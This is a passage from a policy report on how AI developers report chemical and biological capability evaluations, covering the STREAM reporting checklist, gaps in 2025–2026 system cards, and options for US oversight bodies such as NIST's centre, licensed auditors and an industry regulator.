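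| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

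No test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with expert scores for comparison has to meet 20, since the developer doesn't need to describe graders or explain the lack of a human comparison.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A system card earns one point for meeting both, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is an interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A result reported as "34%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 40%" earns half a point, and adding "from ten runs" earns the other half. A card that gives the number of runs but no interval earns nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a system card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion. They kept the half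 point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

All the information has to be in one document. A developer gets no credit for expert scores it leaves out of its system card, even if the scientists who made the benchmark published them. Few readers will look up missing scores for a dozen tests.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks, as with any reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody should use the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They argue that a full description lets outsiders see a test's weaknesses, and they say they made the questions specific to discourage empty answers. For example, STREAM asks whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, while a vaguer checklist might ask how the company developed the test.

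That reply holds only if a competent person reads the description. In ProtocolQA, a benchmark that several companies use, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A developer could describe ProtocolQA perfectly and earn every point. A biologist might notice the problem from the description, but nobody would notice it from the points alone. The grades are useful for finding gaps in a system card, but ranking companies by them would be misleading.

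### One sentence, rewritten

Here is the claim about the virology test again, with the missing details supplied. All the figures are invented.

> We gave the model all 200 questions of a virology troubleshooting test. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true one. We tested version 4.1, which we released on 2 November. We turned off the output filters but left the model's safety training in place. It refused 12 questions on every attempt, and we marked those as wrong. The model had web search. Over ten attempts at each question, it averaged 34%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 40% for questions of this kind. For comparison, 24 virologists with PhDs, whom we recruited through two professional societies, averaged 41%. They had web search but no AI, and up to 30 minutes per question. Before the test, we told a government AI institute that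 we would rule out expert-level troubleshooting only if the whole interval lay below the experts' average. If it had not, we would have kept stricter filters on and paid for a trial with volunteers.

The original sentence was true, because 34% is less than 41%, but it left out the 12 refused questions, which give readers of the longer version a reason to doubt the conclusion. Those questions are 6% of the test. If the model could have answered all of them, its score would have been 40%, with an interval of about 34% to 46%. That interval includes the experts' average, so by the developer's own rule the test would not have ruled the capability out. Readers can't tell how many of the 12 the model knew, but they can ask the developer to repeat the test on a version of the model without safety training.

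Even the longer version would not earn full marks. The experts' average has no uncertainty interval, and with only 24 experts it could be several points off. The developer also hasn't described the threat, given an example question or explained who wrote the answer key. STREAM lets a developer describe the threat once for all its biology tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, would also have the developer report the physical constraints that remain after the model has removed an obstacle.

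The rewritten claim is nearly twenty times as long as the original, and companies often write system cards in a hurry before a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that the standard mostly asks for facts that a careful tester already has, and that many of the criteria take only a few sentences. They supply a three-page template with blanks to fill in, and suggest that outside evaluators complete the parts they know best. (The working group that NTI runs plans a shared template too.)

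This is convincing for most of the items in the example, since anyone who ran the test knows how many questions it had. It is less convincing for the expert comparison, which requires a substantial study if nobody has done one. Under STREAM, a report can instead explain why there is no comparison and give another reference point, such as a stronger model's score.

A template also doesn't give the safety team more time to think about the results. STREAM asks the developer to publish how long the team had the results before the model's release. That won't remove the time pressure, but a company might hesitate to report that its team had only two days.

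### What developers left out in 2025

For a review written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Epoch AI looked at what eight companies had published about their biological evaluations. Benchmarks, which it defined as closed-ended questions with automatic marking, made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. As far as Epoch AI knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran biological evaluations.

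Outsiders could interpret the benchmarks best, because scientists had usually published the method and some example questions. Epoch AI had to take most of the other results on trust. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without AI. Those without AI, who had only the internet, scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, which is impossible if the highest score is 100%. The system card gave neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme, so readers could not tell what the threshold meant. Epoch AI also wanted to know how hard the companies had tried to get the models' best performance, and who had done the red-teaming.

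Some of these omissions may be justified, because details about biological weapons can be hazardous. STREAM therefore accepts redacted example questions, and attestations in place of other sensitive details.

This answer is good enough for sample questions. The Opus 4 system card described one private test of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, but they could have if the card had included one question with the organism and technique removed. The answer is weaker for other details, because developers decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish, and STREAM lets them count proprietary methods as well as dangerous ones. Only the attestor can stop a company from overusing the exception. Hazard also can't explain some omissions, such as the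 maximum score on a marking scheme, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published the cards. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, at least in part, but its account of another test met only 8 of 22. None of Anthropic's accounts met more than 11 of 23, and none of Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19.

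The companies could have done much better simply by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one card, and eight of those were met fully. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see improvement but not how good the model was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI had run the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice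 per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder form it recommends, in which the model must select every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement.

None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they all lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

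The grading was partly a matter of judgement, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to minimise the role of judgement. Two people graded most of the tests separately, then discussed their differences with a third and settled a few by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object.

### System cards in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives much more for a reader to work with. Its biology section includes the Virology Capabilities Test under another name:

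| STREAM group | What OpenAI reports | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The concern is help for novices in creating known severe threats; 31% is the "indicative threshold" | An example question, and when OpenAI set the threshold |
| Construction and grading | 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote and peer-reviewed; credit only for selecting every true statement | Nothing important |
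| Elicitation | "A variety" of methods across all the tests | The prompts, tools and limits for this test |
| Model performance | 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct | An interval and the number of attempts |
| Baseline | 36 virologists averaged 22.1%; about a fifth of them reached 31% | How much time and which tools the experts had |
| Interpretation | Three of four tests of this kind exceeded their thresholds, so OpenAI treats the capability as "High" | How many tests would have had to do so |

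The description of the test would probably earn full marks, but the account of elicitation would not meet the minimum, which requires a list of methods for each test. Giving the score to two decimal places suggests more precision than 322 questions can provide.

OpenAI has made two clear improvements since the o3 card. It now uses the harder form of the virology test. It also publishes an indicative threshold for each biology test and explains where the threshold came from, after Reed and colleagues urged it in 2025 to share its internal indicative thresholds more publicly. But the biology section still lacks example questions and a detailed description of elicitation, as all three cards did in 2025.

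The most useful addition is the second score, which counts refusals as successes. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90.00%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. If OpenAI had published only the unadjusted scores, readers would have seen two of the four tests exceed their thresholds instead of three. OpenAI also warns that the model refused more often than its predecessors, so large jumps in some of the adjusted scores mostly reflect its safety training and not new ability.

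The card includes outside results from SecureBio, which measured 57.8% on the virology test with a pre-release version of Astra. This falls between OpenAI's two figures, as one might expect, because SecureBio excludes refused questions. Without the scoring rules, a reader might have thought the two organisations disagreed.

OpenAI also tests for a higher level, "Critical", at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or could do all the work without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, including 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on one and 0.40 against 0.60 on another. Publishing each score with its threshold comes close to stating what would have changed the conclusion, though OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a model reached the threshold on only one of the four tests. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based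 three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic published thresholds for its individual tests in 2025 but seems to have moved away from them since. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company revised its safety policy in February 2026 to put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement. They still want it to publish beforehand examples of evidence that would raise its estimate of the risk, even if it later changes its mind about them.

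Anthropic also divides its account between documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August separately from its system cards, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under STREAM's one-document rule, a system card gets no credit for that explanation unless the card repeats it. A short summary with a link would probably serve readers just as well as the full explanation.

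A larger difficulty is that benchmarks no longer provide most of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" means chemical and biological) found that the company relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and judged its ideas and advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming of this kind, so a perfect grade would tell readers little about the evidence behind the decision. (Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and the contents list of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that its card has a section on biological threats too.)

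STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials, but McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting them. They suggest that developers explain how the researchers chose the task, and refer them to CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Many of STREAM's benchmark criteria would apply to red-teaming with little change. For example, a developer could report how many experts took part, their qualifications, how long they spent and how much they agreed.

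The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the threshold. But because Anthropic had published the test conditions, they could also criticise one of its automated tests, a task about designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which cost 50 dollars. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspected that the model could have done better with a larger budget.

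They could not check the experts' judgements in the same way. Outside evaluators had examined the model for some other risks, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones. When evidence depends on the opinions of a few people, even a very detailed system card is a poor substitute for an independent evaluator who can question them.

Outside evaluators also have to report the conditions they worked under. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could use for each test and whether the developer paid for the work. If its access was too limited to assess something properly, it says so publicly. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity but also reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

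## Who should write the standard and who should check compliance

OpenAI chose to publish its thresholds and to let SecureBio test its models before release. No federal law required it to do either, and NIST could not have penalised it for refusing. The effect of a standard for these tests will depend partly on who writes it, who checks that developers follow it, and what a developer loses by ignoring it.

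### How NIST's mandate has changed

NIST has worked on dangerous-capability evaluations since October 2023, but it has never had the power to require one.

| Date | What the government did | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's order gave NIST the job of writing guidance on testing | Report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government; NIST's guidance was voluntary |
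| 2024 | The AI Safety Institute made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing; both companies signed by choice |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the 2023 order | Nothing; the duty to report ended |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate leading models for national security risks, in partnership with developers | Nothing |
| May 2026 | CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Nothing; the companies signed by choice |
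| June 2026 | President Trump ordered a classified test of hacking ability and a framework for government review before release | Nothing; the order rules out compulsory licensing |
| September 2026 | The White House agreed an accord with six companies | Keep a promise that the President called "morally binding" |

The May 2026 agreements build on those of 2024, which the Trump administration had renegotiated, according to US officials cited by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the companies agreed to supply models with few safeguards or none. That should help evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge. A group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) evaluates the models under CAISI, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National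 Institutes of Health, among others. The government disclosed neither the terms of the agreements nor what it would do if a model did badly.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role to agencies other than NIST. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop the test and the framework, and only had to consult NIST. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them. Because the test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", a model with alarming biology capabilities but ordinary hacking ability might never qualify.

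Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration presented the framework to leading companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. A source told her that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", though a model apparently had to meet both descriptions. The framework seems to have left out open-weight models.

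OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks, including testing by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 4 October the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Eight days later, Reuters reported that officials from NIST's testing centre would move to the White House.

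NIST's centre, now CAISSI, still leads unclassified evaluations of biological capabilities, and still depends on voluntary agreements to get the models.

### What the centre can afford

The centre has 10 million dollars a year, according ​to ABC News, to cover all its work on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and foreign models. A wiki page, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, gives the same figure for the institute's initial budget in March 2024. If both are right, the budget has not grown in more than two years, while models have become much more capable and more companies have agreed to testing. NIST gives no budget or staff numbers on the centre's page.

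Salaries are one difficulty. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says a body that tests frontier models should expect to pay a good AI engineer about a million dollars a year. At that salary, the centre's whole budget would cover ten engineers and leave nothing for computing or laboratory work. Government pay is far lower, so the centre can afford more people, but it has to find engineers willing to give up most of what they could earn elsewhere.

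CAISI buys some of its biological expertise from outside. In October 2025 the consulting company Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. CAISI can place orders worth up to 3 million dollars under the agreement, but it may spend much less. Signature Science also offers red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies.

Three million dollars would pay for writing many questions, but not for a large laboratory trial. A trial that could detect a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 10% would take roughly 134,000 hours of volunteers' time. At $20 an hour, paying the volunteers would cost about $2.7 million, not including equipment or staff.

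### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the controls also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the administration lifted them around the start of July.

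Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and he mentions no test result that led to either restriction. The government restricted and restored Anthropic's models before 1 August, the agencies' deadline for producing the threshold that the President had ordered on 2 June. Companies were still unsure of the definitions in August, so officials probably had no agreed threshold to apply in June.

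Officials may have had good reasons, such as classified evidence, and anyone who suspects a serious danger can't wait for a committee to finish a standard. But without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer, the evidence changed or Anthropic negotiated well. Other developers also can't learn from the episode what to fix before their own releases. With an agreed test, the department could have said which result led to the restriction and which would end it.

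The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every future model, which makes the review programme voluntary in name only. That seems partly right. No rule requires a company to take part, but one that has seen the government disable a competitor's model has a strong reason to cooperate.

### Six ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a developer risks |
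|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary NIST guidance | NIST, after public comment | Nobody, unless a customer asks | Criticism |
| NIST standards made binding | NIST, with Congress or government buyers adopting the result | A government body or approved laboratories | Fines or lost contracts |
| Licensed private auditors | Auditors propose methods and the government approves them | The auditors | Fines and, in an emergency, suspension of the model |
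| An industry self-regulatory body | The body's board, under government supervision | The body's own staff | Extra testing or other sanctions |
| Classified government testing | Defence, intelligence or energy agencies | The same agencies | Depends on the law; nothing formal at present |
| The EU's code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

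### NIST guidance, voluntary or binding

Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that voluntary standards that anyone can help write are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, because practical constraints rule out the ideal way. NIST can revise its guidance without waiting for Congress, and engineers who know that a method has failed can say so in their comments. But careless developers, whose tests most need checking, can ignore the guidance. NIST also has to finish the guidance it starts, and its draft on misuse has been pending since early 2025.

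Government purchasing can make a standard compulsory for some companies without a new law. Federal agencies already have to use encryption products that have passed tests against a NIST standard, so companies that want those customers follow it. Thomas suggests doing the same for AI by making compliance with CAISI-approved standards a condition of federal contracts. This would work well for companies that want to sell to the government, but a developer that gives its model away, or sells only abroad, would lose nothing by refusing. The approach also requires enough accredited laboratories to check compliance.

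A law could apply to every developer in the American market. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out one version. A regulator would set minimum standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and would have emergency powers subject to prompt court review.

OpenAI has proposed compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. Commenting on that proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. For example, if CAISI had two biology teams, each needing the full 30-day deadline to test one model, and five companies submitted models in the same week, three could lawfully release theirs untested. The law's effectiveness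 would therefore be limited by CAISI's budget. The institute also objects that the proposal does not define "severe risk", a term on which several of the proposal's duties depend.

### Licensed private auditors

The most detailed plan for private auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Harvard's Belfer Center has also proposed licensed auditors, and Virginia is studying a framework for them.

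Under the bill, a would-be auditor sends the Commerce Department a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods. A new Under Secretary for AI Security licenses the auditor if its plan is adequate and it is independent of the AI industry. The largest developers must then hire a licensed auditor and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor reports at least every six months, and the developer publishes the report with a reason for each redaction. Breaking these rules can cost a developer up to a million dollars per violation per day.

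This would entitle outside checkers to much of what they now need permission to get, such as the log of every test run. Private firms could also pay for specialists whom NIST's centre can't afford. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, which would be a simple form of interlaboratory comparison.

Letting each developer choose its auditor is a weakness. Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an auditor from holding shares in the company, but not from wanting to keep it as a customer. Auditors could also propose different benchmarks, so reassuring reports on two companies might not be comparable.

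Some of the definitions would cause particular trouble in biology:

- Auditors must judge whether risk is low enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A score of 60 on the hundred troubleshooting questions says little about the risk and nothing about the benefits.
- The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a biological weapon that is "not publicly available", and excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere in similar form. But a chatbot could help a beginner by explaining public information patiently and spotting his mistakes. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that counts.
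- The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The 2023 order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences from 10²³, a thousand times lower. Most specialised biological models would therefore escape the bill twice over, because they are too small and not general enough.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. If the Secretary had published test methods relevant to the danger, the department would have to apply them before making a final order. The Fable 5 case lacked a similar requirement. But the duty would apply only if the Secretary had published such methods, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to publish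 any.

Congress has also considered a June draft that would have written CAISI into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would also have certified the auditors, a job that the July bill gives to the new Under Secretary. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Under the July bill, the Secretary could act first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's approach would protect developers better against a mistaken order, but a judge would have to weigh technical evidence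 while the danger was still developing.

### An industry body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers in the United States. It is a private body that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering one under the SEC, according to Fortune (2026).

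The September accord may lead to something similar. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. No supervised body yet exists to enforce the promises the companies have made.

Thomas's main argument for such a body is that developers know their models best and can pay for expert staff, and that Congress has often given industry bodies freedoms over pay and rule-making that it denies to government agencies. The danger is that companies will write rules they can all meet. For a biology test, they might agree on thresholds just above their current models' scores.

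He would guard against this by giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public seats and 10 industry seats. Government could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. The money would come from a levy on computing providers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw it. These protections and compulsory membership would both require a law. Without one, companies in the accord could leave when a test became inconvenient.

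The board does not have to write the tests itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a model in which independent technical organisations keep evaluation standards up to date and accredited evaluators apply them. This would at least separate the people who choose the tests from the companies whose products are tested.

### Classified testing and the European code

OpenAI acknowledges in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no company or industry body can match federal agencies' classified intelligence, experts in defence against chemical and biological weapons, and secure computing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before powerful models go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A department that can use secret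 evidence about real attackers could build a more realistic threat model than any university could.

The drawback is that few people can check its work or prepare for it. Nolan quotes ARI's objection to the unpublished August framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Smaller companies seem even worse off, since only a handful of firms attended the briefing. Trahan argues that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

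The European Union combines compulsory duties with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Signing the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The code lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess, and in most cases it calls for outside evaluators. Under the Act as passed, the European Commission could start fining developers of these models in August 2026.

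This arrangement puts the duty in law and leaves the technical detail in a document that is easier to update. But the code lets developers choose many of their own tests and define the levels of risk they will accept, so two companies could comply while using biology tests that can't be compared. A common NIST test method would help too, because the code calls for state-of-the-art evaluation without specifying one test.

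### Whether standards now would preserve immature methods

Critics of early standards fear that a poor test, once written into law, will last longer than it should. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared American state bills with approaches abroad up to June 2026, offers some evidence for this. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If lawmakers copy industry practice, they will also copy its faults, which in 2025 included biology tests with no published confidence intervals.

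The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger in some ways but add to it in another. The Under Secretary would review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year, and could withdraw an auditor's licence if its methods became obsolete. But the Under Secretary could only raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶, not lower it. If better training methods let a much smaller model give the same dangerous help, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

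ARI wants standards that never fall below a level already set. This is sensible for safeguards, which a government might otherwise weaken under pressure, but it could make tests harder to correct. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 60 on the hundred questions, and a later trial shows that beginners get no useful help from models below 75. The evidence would justify raising the threshold, but doing so would look like weakening the standard.

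NIST's tests of DNA screening suggest a way around the problem. NIST supplies new sequences every month, while the procedure and pass marks stay the same. Biology questions take far longer to write, but this shows that a stable standard doesn't require a fixed set of questions. The main danger is writing a particular benchmark or number into a law that is hard to amend. Delaying a standard is also risky, because officials can still restrict a model without one, as they did in June.

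### Whether NIST can be both partner and judge

CAISI helps companies develop voluntary standards and evaluates the same companies' models. It also has to promote American dominance of international AI standards. An official who finds that a leading American model is dangerous may therefore make that part of the centre's mission harder.

Partnership with developers does help testing. Developers lend the centre models with their safeguards removed, and they might share less with an agency that could fine them. NIST has long tested face-recognition software without regulating anyone, but the companies that make that software want to be tested. AI developers have less to gain from being tested, and they can end a voluntary agreement.

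The centre's publications give some reason for concern. It has released assessments of named Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, but has disclosed much less about its tests of unreleased American models. The difference is partly innocent, because anyone may test an open-weight model, while access to an unreleased one comes with a duty of confidentiality. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the centre has ever asked an American company to delay a release, or what happened if it did.

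Thomas would divide the centre. A new supervisor elsewhere in the Commerce Department would test models before release, while NIST would keep standards and assessments of foreign models. NIST could then write the method without judging a partner by it. But this would split a small group of experts, which is a serious drawback when the whole centre has $10 million a year. An easier first step would be for the centre to publish, some months after each release, whether it had tested the model, for how long, and whether it had recommended changes.

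### Whether unclassified work can cover biology

NIST's centre does only unclassified evaluations, and the classified programme that began in June 2026 covers only hacking. Unless TRAINS or another agency does classified biological testing that the government has not announced, evaluating the most sensitive questions in biology may be nobody's responsibility.

Much of the work can be done without secret information. The laboratory trial of early 2026 used harmless materials and ordinary volunteers, and it produced some of the best evidence so far on whether chatbots help beginners. Doing this work openly also keeps academic virologists involved, since few have security clearances.

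Other parts seem to need classified work. Evaluators have to guess what real attackers know and where they get stuck, and intelligence agencies may have better information. Thomas thinks sensitive biological testing would require security clearances even under an industry body, which is one of his reasons for keeping foreign companies out of it. He also thinks the SEC lacks both the expertise and the clearances.

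The government could measure how much the secret evidence adds by having an unclassified team and a classified team each assess the same ten models and decide which ones need stricter safeguards. If the teams agree on all ten, the open test is probably good enough for most decisions. If the classified team flags three models that the unclassified team passed, the agencies could publish that number without the reasons, and NIST would know that its test had a gap. Ten models would be too few for precise statistics but enough to reveal a large difference.

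### How to tell whether a standard works

Very few researchers have studied whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, according to *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026). NIST commissioned the report, which does not necessarily represent the agency's views. Lane, an economist, suggests that evaluators first set out how the money and effort put into a standard are supposed to lead to a document, then to a change in behaviour, and then to the final goal. They would then estimate what would have happened without the standard.

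Estimating a standard's effect requires comparing the laboratories that adopted it with those that didn't. Suppose that NIST publishes a standard for biology benchmarks, and that scores from the laboratories that adopt it typically differ from one another by 17 points before adoption and 10 points a year later. If the difference among laboratories that didn't adopt it fell from 18 points to 15 over the same year, perhaps because everyone had better software, the standard's share of the 7-point improvement is closer to 4 points.

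Even that figure may be too generous. Adoption is voluntary, so careful laboratories may adopt first, and they might have improved faster anyway. Lane warns about this kind of self-selection. NIST could reduce the problem by offering early help to a randomly chosen half of the laboratories that want to adopt the standard, then comparing the two halves. But only a handful of laboratories can test biology, so the result would be very uncertain.

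The final goal of a testing standard is to prevent serious harm, not just to bring laboratories into closer agreement. Biological attacks are so rare that a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the standard works. Evaluators will have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether a second laboratory reaches the same decision about a model, or whether developers add safeguards when a result calls for them. Adoption is easier to measure, but organisations could adopt a bad standard because it is easy to pass.

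Good evidence would cost money. Lane mentions a proposal to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research programme with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The same sum would take half of the centre's annual budget, although a study that used existing data could cost far less. NIST should record how far laboratories' results differ before it issues the final version of its benchmark guidance. Otherwise, nobody will be able to show later how much difference the guidance made.
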